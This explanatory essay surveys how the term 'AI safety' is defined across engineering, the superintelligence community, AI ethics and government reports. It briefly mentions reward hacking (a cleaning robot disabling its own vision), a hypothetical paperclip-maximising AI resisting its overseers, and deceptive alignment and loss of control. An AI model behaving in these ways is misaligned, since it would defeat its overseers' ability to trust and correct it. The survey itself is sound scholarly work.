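# What the term "AI safety" covers: weapons, manipulation, children and jobs

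## What "safety" means, and where the phrase "AI safety" came from

"AI safety" is the usual name for work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm, but people disagree about which harms it covers. Some researchers use it mainly for work on the danger that future machines will escape human control and wipe out humanity. Other people use it for keeping chatbots fit for children, limiting AI weapons and persuasion, or protecting jobs. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three current definitions: all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, work on catastrophes from future systems, and a branch of safety engineering. Engineers were using the word "safety" in a fairly exact sense well before the phrase "AI safety" existed.

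### Safety in engineering

The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" in their guide for people who draft standards (ISO/IEC, 1990). In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Ibrahim Habli (2024), a safety researcher at the University of York, keeps that wording for AI and adds only that the harm must come from the use of AI. The terms "harm", "risk" and "unacceptable" each need explaining.

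*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) lists three things that safety engineers traditionally protect from harm: human health, property and the environment. Harm to health mostly means death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological injury, though aviation engineers also worry about cockpit displays so crowded that a pilot reacts too late. Some standards define harm more narrowly. The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the main standard for electronic safety systems, counts damage to property or the environment only when it hurts people. Under either definition, an unfair loan decision is wrong but is not a core safety problem.

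Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. With a car's brakes, for example, the harm is an injury to someone inside or outside the car. If the brakes fail once in every 10 million hours of driving, and one failure in five injures somebody, then a million cars each driven 400 hours a year will have about 40 failures and cause about eight injuries annually. The likelihood is that rate of injury, and the severity is how bad the injuries are, from bruises at parking speed to deaths on a motorway. Engineers can reduce the likelihood by adding a second, independent brake circuit, which makes total failure rarer, and reduce the severity by capping the car's speed.

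This arithmetic doesn't settle whether the car is safe. Eight injuries a year may be fewer than older cars cause but still more than a regulator will permit, and somebody has to decide which comparison matters. Electropedia's entry *tolerable risk* (2013), part of an online vocabulary for electrical engineers, defines the term as risk that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Context matters because the same brakes may be good enough for a delivery van on flat streets but not for a bus on mountain roads. Society's values also change, so a death rate that drivers put up with in 1960 would be unacceptable now. Once people have decided how much risk is acceptable, engineers can express it as a target probability of dangerous failure, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains. Because that target depends on a value judgement,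 Habli asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else. A driver gets the benefit of a fast car while pedestrians bear part of the risk, so he argues that the people affected, or regulators on their behalf, should have a say.

Brakes can also meet their specification and still be unsafe. If the designers never considered ice, a car may slide into a wall without any part having failed. Carmakers have a separate standard for this, ISO 21448. It covers performance limits and foreseeable misuse in systems that have no fault, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal on Chinese engineering terminology. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that AI developers tend to lose this distinction when they show that a model does what they intended and call that safety.

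### Safety, security and general-purpose AI

Suppose instead that the brakes fail because someone has hacked the car. The injuries may be identical, but engineers call protection against deliberate attack or misuse *security*. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient notices accidental corruption. An adversary could alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against deliberate changes requires cryptography and a secret key. Although safety and security call for different tools, a failure of one often causes a failure of the other, as when the hacked car crashes.

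Safety and security are also judged by different standards. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that engineers judge safety against the risk a society will tolerate, and security against a policy the system's owner writes. A company could therefore enforce its own rules perfectly and still expose the public to a risk the public never accepted.

The line between safety and security is less clear with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a poison intends to harm a person, but is not necessarily attacking the chatbot. Lin and colleagues would reserve "safety" for unintended harm, and they note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025, a scientific review by an international expert panel, uses the word more broadly to include malicious use. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

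Most of these engineering methods also assume that somebody knows what the system is for. Brakes have a single purpose, as did most AI systems until a few years ago. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how developers used to train a language model for a particular task, such as translation. Later models, including GPT-3, could add numbers, summarise documents, answer questions and write poetry from written instructions. *General-purpose AI* means a model or system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that writes, codes and translates.

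This makes risk much harder to estimate. For software that reads traffic signs, Habli notes, an engineer can name a specific hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and ask how often it will happen and what the consequences will be. A chatbot may help one person with homework and answer another's question about chest pain. Its developers often avoid specifying a purpose, and the businesses that build products on it often cannot examine the model or its training data. Likelihood, severity and acceptability still apply, but nobody has a complete list of the situations to assess.

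### The superintelligence community and the name

Most of the people who made AI safety a subject in its own right were thinking about machines more intelligent than humans, not product standards. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Burden et al. trace the subject from Good's argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build a benevolent superintelligence, which he called Friendly AI. The institute later turned to the dangers and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity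 Institute at Oxford in 2005. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the argument that a sufficiently capable machine with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, would have reason to resist its overseers and turn everything within reach into paperclips.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, give "Machine Ethics" and "Friendly AI" as earlier names for work on the problem. They credit Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI Safety" in 2010, as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". Yampolskiy has an interest in that claim, but the paper does allow that someone may have used the phrase informally before, and it mentions a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title. It also estimates that only about 100 people worldwide were working on the problem full-time.

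Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase. This seems right about what early users cared about most. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat the failures of existing systems as warnings of what a superintelligence might do, with no chance of recovery. But their timeline of failures includes image-tagging software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a content filter that let through inappropriate material, and a fatal crash of a self-driving car, so discrimination and unsuitable content were already included, if only as examples.

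By about 2015 the breadth of the phrase had become useful. *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, describes the adoption of "AI safety" as an attempt to make work on human extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one insider's reading of other people's motives, but the essay's example, a 2016 paper, fits it.

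### "Concrete Problems" and machine learning

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about *accidents*, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and they argued that one could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot:

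- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (negative side effects).
- Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but people cannot check every decision (scalable oversight).
- While trying out new techniques, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
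- It applies habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Researchers could study all five on existing machine-learning systems. AI safety now had a technical research agenda that students could work on without embarrassment, even if they thought superintelligence was science fiction.

The research agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not cover every safety problem. Under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", Amodei and colleagues briefly listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. "Abuse" meant using machine learning to attack or harm people, and "policy" meant responding to its economic and social consequences. They supported work on these problems and said it overlapped with their own, but did not say whether it was part of AI safety or only bordered on it.

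Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give a different history, in which the field grew out of decades of systems engineering. They searched two databases of academic literature up to November 2023, added papers by following references from influential work, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The yearly number of papers rose from 2016 onwards. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where systems go wrong because their data are corrupted or unusual, and extinction was far from the centre of most of this work. The method favours that result, though, because the search combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and so would have included work by engineers who never called it AI safety. They acknowledge that it also left out the online forums where much of the superintelligence community published. Their review is good evidence that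 the methods came from engineering, but weaker evidence about who made the phrase popular.

### AI ethics

Meanwhile, other researchers were studying harm from AI under the name *AI ethics*. This field is concerned with discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of accountability and other harms to people and groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers look mostly at systems already in use. Suppose a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend gives Black defendants higher risk scores. A safety researcher may look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask how past policing affected the data, who chose to use the software, and how a defendant can challenge the score. The remedies include regulation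 and involving affected people in the design, as well as changes to the code.

Critics on the ethics side say that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers complain in return that a demand for "justice" gives them little they can build. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and only 609 as both. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

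The labels behind these figures are rough because they depend on which keywords a paper contains. By the same labels, 51% of authors with at least two papers counted as mixed. Researchers are more clearly separated by whom they write with than by which topics they are willing to think about.

### ChatGPT and Bletchley

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, AI safety was largely a matter for specialists, and some of them were moving away from the phrase. *Alignment and safety part one*, from a 2021 doctoral thesis, reports that technical researchers on extinction risk had come to prefer "AI alignment", roughly the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. In *AI safety*, a University of Nottingham blog post, Nerlich (2024) used the news database Nexis to show that use of "AI safety" in English-language coverage rose sharply soon after ChatGPT's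 release.

Governments also adopted the phrase. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute, which it has since renamed the AI Security Institute. The summit's discussion paper covered misuse, loss of control and "societal harms", which Fearnley and Habli note included bias and disruption to labour markets. They see this as an example of "concept creep", the gradual widening of a harm-related concept. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Nerlich, an outsider to the subject, remarked that this kind of safety was not like seatbelts in cars.

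Military use, manipulation, suitability for children and the labour market are good test cases for any definition of AI safety, because each is hard to describe in engineering vocabulary for a different reason. A weapon that hits its target has not malfunctioned, because someone intended the harm. Manipulation acts on a person's judgement, which is not on the list of health, property and environment, although it sometimes leads to damage to health. With children, the difficulty is deciding what is acceptable, since the same chatbot answer may be harmless to an adult and bad for a ten-year-old. An AI system can also put people out of work by doing exactly what its makers hoped it would.

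## Three definitions of AI safety, and what each leaves out

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat AI safety as a field of research and ask which projects belong to it. The boundaries of a field influence who reviews papers, who gets grants and whom governments invite as experts.

Under their broad definition, the Safety Conception, a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harm may be large or small, present or future, and the method can be anything from mathematics to drafting a law. Harm during development counts too, so a study of the energy used in training, or of the people who process the training data, would qualify even if nobody ever used the model.

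Under the catastrophic definition, AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future systems. A chatbot that gives people bad medical advice today doesn't fit this focus, because the harm is too small and is already happening. Someone who thinks the field is primarily, but not exclusively, about future catastrophes can still consistently work on medical advice, but will give it lower priority.

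The engineering definition counts work as AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineers: identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. This goes further than advising AI researchers to learn from safety engineers, which hardly anyone disputes. Testing how a model handles unfamiliar data qualifies. The definition leaves out a philosophical argument that almost any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and a proposal to license models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because neither is engineering, even though both aim to prevent harm, possibly enormous harm.

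*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, records that the participants had no single concise definition of safety. Some meant that a system stays within set limits, for example that a drone never hits the ceiling. Others meant resistance to adversaries, or the system's effects on the people and communities that deal with it. These meanings describe what a safe system does, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort research projects, so almost any item on one list could be combined with almost any item on the other.

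### The definition people profess and the one they follow

The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes the *manifest* concept, the rule people think they are applying, from the *operative* concept, the rule that actually decides cases. If a chess club says it welcomes everyone who likes chess but turns away every beginner, its manifest concept of who can join is broader than its operative one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use this distinction to argue that researchers' manifest concept of AI safety is close to the broad definition, while their operative concept is often narrower.

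Texts cited for the professed definition include Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, which mentions "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. An influential research agenda from 2021 defined machine-learning safety as work to make the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The foremost reason given for creating the AI Alignment Forum, a website where many safety researchers publish, was that misaligned AI may be the greatest danger civilisation has ever faced. Researchers often treat bias, misinformation and the concentration of private power as marginal to AI safety or outside it, although all of them plainly involve harm.

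This evidence consists of selected quotations, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as support for the broad definition, but that paper was about unintended harm from poor design, which leaves out deliberate misuse. They also quote an introduction to "AGI safety" by the researcher Richard Ngo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. They read his phrase as another name for the whole field, but it could equally name one part of it. A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to the extinction problem, contrasts the safety challenges of AGI with those of "narrow" AI and expresses doubt that the first merely extend the second. Even this post takes for granted that ordinary systems have safety challenges. Burden et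 al. use the term "AI existential safety" for work on risks at least as morally significant as human extinction, and people who add such a qualifier usually think "AI safety" alone covers more.

An organisation's actions are better evidence of how it defines AI safety than what it writes about itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, so a company with separate teams is presumably not following the broad definition. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), studied how one community of safety researchers sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They found that its foundations included effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great moral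 weight to the distant future. This is evidence that the community uses the catastrophic definition in practice. They deliberately left out parallel communities, so their study can't show how everyone else uses the phrase.

### What falls outside even the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that even "all harm from AI" doesn't cover every complaint about AI, and their main examples are power and legitimacy. Suppose a city lets a company's software decide who gets social housing, and the software makes fewer mistakes than the officials did. A tenant could still ask who gave the company the right to set the criteria, and reducing the error rate further wouldn't answer that question.

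A rejected applicant might also want an explanation. If people are owed reasons for decisions about their lives, explaining the software has value even when it prevents no future mistake. Some researchers work on ways to tell applicants what would have had to be different for the answer to be yes. Accountability also has value beyond prevention, since its main purpose is justice for people a system has already harmed. The definition leaves out hopeful work too, such as research on whether AI could make new forms of political representation possible.

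One of their footnotes contains a less obvious exclusion. Researchers who work on preventing an outcome normally assume that it is harmful and that someone can tell when it has happened. Scholars who question those assumptions, for instance by asking whether any measurement can capture fairness, are often doing something other than AI safety. This would exclude the argument over whether job displacement is a harm or an acceptable consequence of progress, even though AI safety researchers can't start work on displacement until someone has settled it.

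Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields at once, so leaving it out of AI safety doesn't imply that it is less worthwhile. The boundary also depends on what counts as harm. Anyone who thinks that being governed without consent is itself a harm will bring the tenant's first question back into AI safety.

### The four concerns under each definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves include economic harms and state warfare in the broad definition. The other results in the table follow from the wording of the definitions. The engineering definition restricts methods and doesn't directly specify which harms matter, so its column uses the traditional engineering list of human health, property and the environment.

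| Concern | Broad definition | Catastrophic definition | Engineering definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Included, because weapons kill and injure. Whether a state has the right to use them is a separate question. | Partly included: AI that could start or escalate a major war, but not one mistaken strike. | Partly included: hitting the wrong target is a hazard, while hitting the right one is the weapon's purpose. |
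| Manipulation | Included when it harms someone, for example through fraud or unhealthy dependence. | Partly included: lasting damage to democracy, or a future system that deceives the people overseeing it. | Partly included: cases that end in injury, severe psychological harm or loss of property. A changed opinion is not on the list. |
| Suitability for children | Included, even when the harm is mild. | Excluded, because harm to individual children is not a catastrophe in this sense, however serious it is for them. | Partly included: engineers already make special allowance for children in toy standards, but merely upsetting content falls below the usual threshold. |
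| Jobs and wages | Included as economic harm. | Mostly excluded, unless people permanently lose their influence over society along with their work. | Excluded, because a lost wage is not damage to health, property or the environment, though unemployment can make people ill. |

Misunderstandings are most likely over the "partly included" entries. For example, two people can agree that AI safety covers manipulation when one is thinking of a pensioner tricked out of her savings and the other of an AI system that lies to its programmers.

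The engineering definition excludes jobs less firmly than the table suggests, because the traditional list of harms, not the engineering method, leaves out jobs and wages. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), safety engineers first define the outcomes they want to avoid, which they call losses, and then look for ways the system could lead to them. An engineer following this procedure could include people losing their jobs among those losses. The paper argues from within safety science, and its own list of harms from automated systems includes lost jobs.

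### Concept creep

The word "safety" once covered physical injuries such as burns and broken bones, but now it sometimes also covers unfair loans, teenage loneliness and human extinction. Fearnley and Habli explain this with "concept creep", a term from psychology that Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way words connected with harm come to cover more over time. His examples included "bullying", which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against other children with less power. Later the word also covered single acts, unintended acts and acts against equals. This extension to milder cases is called vertical creep. The word also came to cover shunning, online abuse and bullying among adults at work. This extension to new kinds of cases is called horizontal creep.

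Fearnley and Habli find both in AI safety. One horizontal extension is to systemic injustice, meaning harm that social structures keep reproducing, such as when hiring software trained on past decisions passes over women. They quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which urged the government in a 2023 report to adopt an expansive definition. The definition's categories ranged from self-driving car crashes to the erosion of democratic institutions and bad working conditions in the AI supply chain.

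Their second horizontal extension is to extinction risk. Calling this an extension is surprising at first, because safety engineering has always centred on preventing death. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create anything of value, neither of which engineers used to assess. That is a fair point about a future in which people survive without control. Extinction itself seems new in its cause and in the evidence available, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a failure rate, as an engineer can for brakes.

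The vertical extension broadens safety from severe psychological injury to emotional wellbeing. Some researchers now want safety tests for language models to include effects on users' emotional wellbeing, or categories such as offensive language. Fearnley and Habli attribute this change partly to the technology, since a chatbot can adapt what it says to each of millions of people, and partly to concern for users who are easily hurt. A conversation that most adults would soon forget may harm a child or someone who is depressed.

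Fearnley and Habli use "creep" as a neutral term, although it sounds like a complaint. They say explicitly that they are not judging whether the change is progress or regress. Haslam was also neutral, because a wider concept can reveal neglected suffering but can also make severe cases seem ordinary. Fearnley and Habli list both kinds of effect for AI without saying whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

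A more serious problem is that their examples don't quite show one word changing over time. They compare what safety engineers mean by "safety" with what people in AI mean by it, and they concede in a footnote that some of the difference comes from this change of setting. If AI researchers never shared the engineers' meaning, their usage didn't widen but was different from the beginning.

### Has the term widened or narrowed?

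Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for starting from the engineers' definition of safety. Many writers see AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, industrial standards with legal weight use the definition, and it is clear enough to measure change against. The second and third reasons make the definition useful for comparison, but they aren't evidence of what the first people to say "AI safety" meant by it.

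Several writers trace the term "AI safety" to concerns about catastrophe. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported for the news site Semafor that for most of the previous decade a small group had used the term for largely theoretical catastrophic risks, while people who worked on algorithmic bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. Roytburg and Miller also start there, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On this account, the term's meaning widened only recently. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans need different names. He suspected that bias researchers were broadening the term to weaken work against extinction, but he called this a guess, and Albergotti's article contains no evidence of such a plan.

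Some of the fiercest critics of the catastrophic definition accept this version of the history and trace it further back. *Whose Safety?* (2026), on anti-Black racism and AI safety, draws on an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas descend from transhumanism and related schools of thought, and through them from eugenics. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate their makers. This ancestry may help explain which problems seemed urgent to the founders, but it is less useful for understanding what the phrase means to a young engineer who has read none of these people.

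Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gives a third history. She told Albergotti that academic researchers first mapped out the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work. This foundational work, she said, "always included a broad definition of safety". In her view, the narrowing came in 2023, when the British government announced an AI Safety Institute concerned with technical problems in future advanced systems. She contrasted this with a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave at the time of the Bletchley summit. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports that Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk" and named threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole.

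The speech shows what American policy was in November 2023, but not what researchers meant ten years earlier. A few months before the speech, Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), which called "the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety" inadequate. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it. So by mid-2023 she already saw a narrower agenda as the prevailing one. Her claim about the foundations could still be true, but only if the narrowing began before the British institute existed.

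Nelson cites that institute as an example of narrowing, while Fearnley and Habli cite it as an example of widening, because its introductory document listed manipulation, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination among the things it would examine. Its programme looked narrow to Nelson compared with the study of algorithmic harm, but it was very wide compared with work on the safety of car brakes and nuclear reactors.

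The three accounts are histories of different things. Fearnley and Habli follow the word "safety" from engineering into AI. Albergotti follows the phrase "AI safety" as a name that a particular group used. Nelson follows an activity, protecting people from algorithmic systems, which many of those who did it called something else. The catastrophic account is the best-supported history of the phrase, though early users also mentioned ordinary failures. Nelson makes a good case about the activity, since people were studying discriminatory software long before ChatGPT. Her account is weakest as a history of the name, because Albergotti reports that researchers on bias thought they were in another field. Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the extinction camp, also questioned whether AI safety and AI ethics were ever united. In a 2023 post reproduced by the trade publication OODA Loop, she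 rejected journalists' talk of a "schism" between them as ahistorical.

Engineering and catastrophe are hard to separate even at the start. Yampolskiy's "AI Safety" was short for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) used engineering vocabulary to call for machines that would provably keep human-friendly values while redesigning themselves.

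### The safety engineers' complaint

Safety engineers complain that AI researchers borrow their terms and misuse them. Heidy Khlaaf made this complaint in March 2023 in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, using the example of a self-driving car. A system requirement states what the designers want the car to do, such as get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement states that the car must not cross a lane boundary in a way that forces other drivers to brake or swerve beyond a stated limit. A car could meet the first requirement and still violate the second. Khlaaf counts alignment as a system requirement, so even when a system's goals are good, someone still has to look for the harm that pursuing them might cause.

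Kroll and colleagues renewed the complaint in July 2026. They object to the assumption that AI is so alien that people must reinvent safety, and they say that many current techniques confuse safety with better functionality. Adversarial testing, filters and further training can all improve a model, but accidents also happen when every part of a system works as intended. One of their examples is a program that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem, which a more accurate prediction of cost would not have fixed.

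AI developers have also borrowed the term *safety case*, which means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the established version with the one used for AI. In the established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the work on AI concentrates on release, when developers argue that their tests have found nothing dangerous enough to stop them. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by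 citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record supports using safety cases for AI only if the methods that produced it carry over.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) applies a similar test to the policies that list the dangerous capabilities AI companies test for. These policies focus on the model and the controls around it, whereas engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its users and the organisation that runs it. The essay concludes that the policies provide something closer to security than safety, and compares them to a gun in a locked cabinet, where the lock keeps out unauthorised users but whether people get shot depends on laws, training and the owner.

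The engineers are persuasive when a familiar term leads people to expect a kind of assurance they aren't getting. Their claim to decide what AI safety covers is weaker, because they disagree about that themselves. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future inventions. But Feakins and colleagues, from the same tradition, sketch a safety case for two hazards that the camp focused on catastrophic risks takes very seriously: a model that can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

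### A loose term as common ground

The disagreement may be useful. Wang describes AI safety as a *boundary object*, a term from the sociology of science for something that gives different communities enough common understanding to work together without agreeing on an exact definition.

Wang mainly compares two American documents. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of 2022 treated discrimination as a safety matter and called for independent audits. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, dealt mainly with models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document without satisfying the other. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, put civil rights, disruption to labour and biosecurity under one heading, so people who would have struggled to agree on a definition could all find something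 in it to support.

Wang also sees a problem with including national security in "safety". Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China can then pass as safety measures, and people stop discussing the possibility that rivalry with China will itself increase the danger. He quotes another passage from Harris's speech, in which she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs and asked whether that is not existential "for her". Wang takes her to be asking whose safety the word refers to, a question that signatories can leave unanswered because the term is vague.

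Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for a shallow form of cooperation between safety and ethics researchers. The two camps attend the same conference but sit on separate panels, and they divide the work so that one side handles fairness and the other alignment. This avoids conflict, but problems that need both sides are neglected, and each side rediscovers what the other already knew. Politicians and companies can also mention the other camp's concerns without changing anything they do. The paper compares research from the two camps and finds that both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that they work on these shared problems together and discuss their disagreements openly, through structured debates and jointly designed tests. To design a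 test for hiring software, for example, the two camps would almost certainly have to decide first whether a biased ranking counts as a safety failure.

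## Where governments, laws and AI companies draw the boundary

Unlike researchers, officials and companies cannot leave the definition of AI safety entirely open, because someone has to write down what a summit will discuss, what an institute will test and which accidents a developer must report. The British government wrote several such documents around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and they did not all define the boundary in the same way.

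### Bletchley: a wide definition and a narrow agenda

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published a week before the summit, was the most wide-ranging. It had sections on misuse, loss of control and "societal harms". The last of these counted "disruption and displacement in labour markets" as a risk to social welfare and named IT, finance and law among the most exposed sectors. Children came up only briefly, in a list of examples that included exposing "young or vulnerable people" to age-restricted material. The paper split manipulation between two sections, counting deliberate disinformation as misuse and a chatbot that unintentionally nudged its users towards harmful acts as a societal harm. The weapons in the misuse section were biological and chemical ones that "bad actors" might make, not those used by armies.

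In the paper, the officials also argued for treating bias as part of the technical problem. They wrote that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system is doing something its developers did not intend. This argument covers only bias that the developers didn't expect, so it leaves out a lender who knows that its scores are skewed and is content with them.

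The discussion paper did not represent government policy. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official introduction to the event, did. It acknowledged that AI safety "does not currently have a universally agreed definition" and proposed "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. This is almost exactly Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, and it covers all four test concerns.

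The same document limited the summit to two kinds of risk from the most advanced systems, misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and "the potential for mass automation" to domestic policy and to existing international bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The government therefore counted job losses as an AI safety issue but kept them off the summit's agenda. Those positions are consistent, since the summit lasted only two days and other bodies were already working on these issues. But anyone who saw only the programme would have concluded that AI safety meant biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

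The Ada Lovelace Institute, which wanted an expansive definition, replied that addressing some risks need not come at the expense of others. It argued that testing before release, accountability for the main companies and public involvement would help with many risks at once, so it made little sense to design them around a few. This is convincing for accountability but less so for testing, because a test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't show whether it treats job applicants fairly. Some delegates also wanted a broader scope. According to the UK government's record of the discussions, it was suggested that wider societal risks might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, although participants called misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

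### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a shared scientific review, and the British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel endorses no policy, but the report is probably the closest thing to an internationally negotiated list of what "AI safety" covers.

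The list has three classes, which differ in how the harm comes about. *Malicious use* is harm that somebody intends, *malfunction* is harm from a system's failure, and *systemic risk* is harm from widespread use. Suppose a chatbot answers medical questions. If a poisoner asks it for a lethal dose, that is malicious use. If a patient gets the wrong dose because the chatbot made up a number, that is malfunction. If doctors rely on it so heavily that they stop noticing its mistakes, the risk is systemic, even though nobody meant harm and the chatbot may be right nearly all the time.

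The report has eight sections on particular risks, and the four concerns are spread unevenly among them.

| Concern | Place in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Military use | No section of its own. Biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks by groups linked to states, come under malicious use. |
| Manipulation | Deliberate influence is malicious use. A gradual loss of people's ability to make their own choices is a systemic risk. |
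| Suitability for children | No section of its own. Sexual images made without consent come under malicious use, and companion chatbots under systemic risks to autonomy, for users of any age. |
| Jobs and wages | A systemic risk with its own section. |

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope for this edition. The 2025 report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new one focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, and leaves the broader social questions to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. The stated reason is an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected. This dilemma is most acute where scientific evidence is most limited, so a scientific review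 is most useful there.

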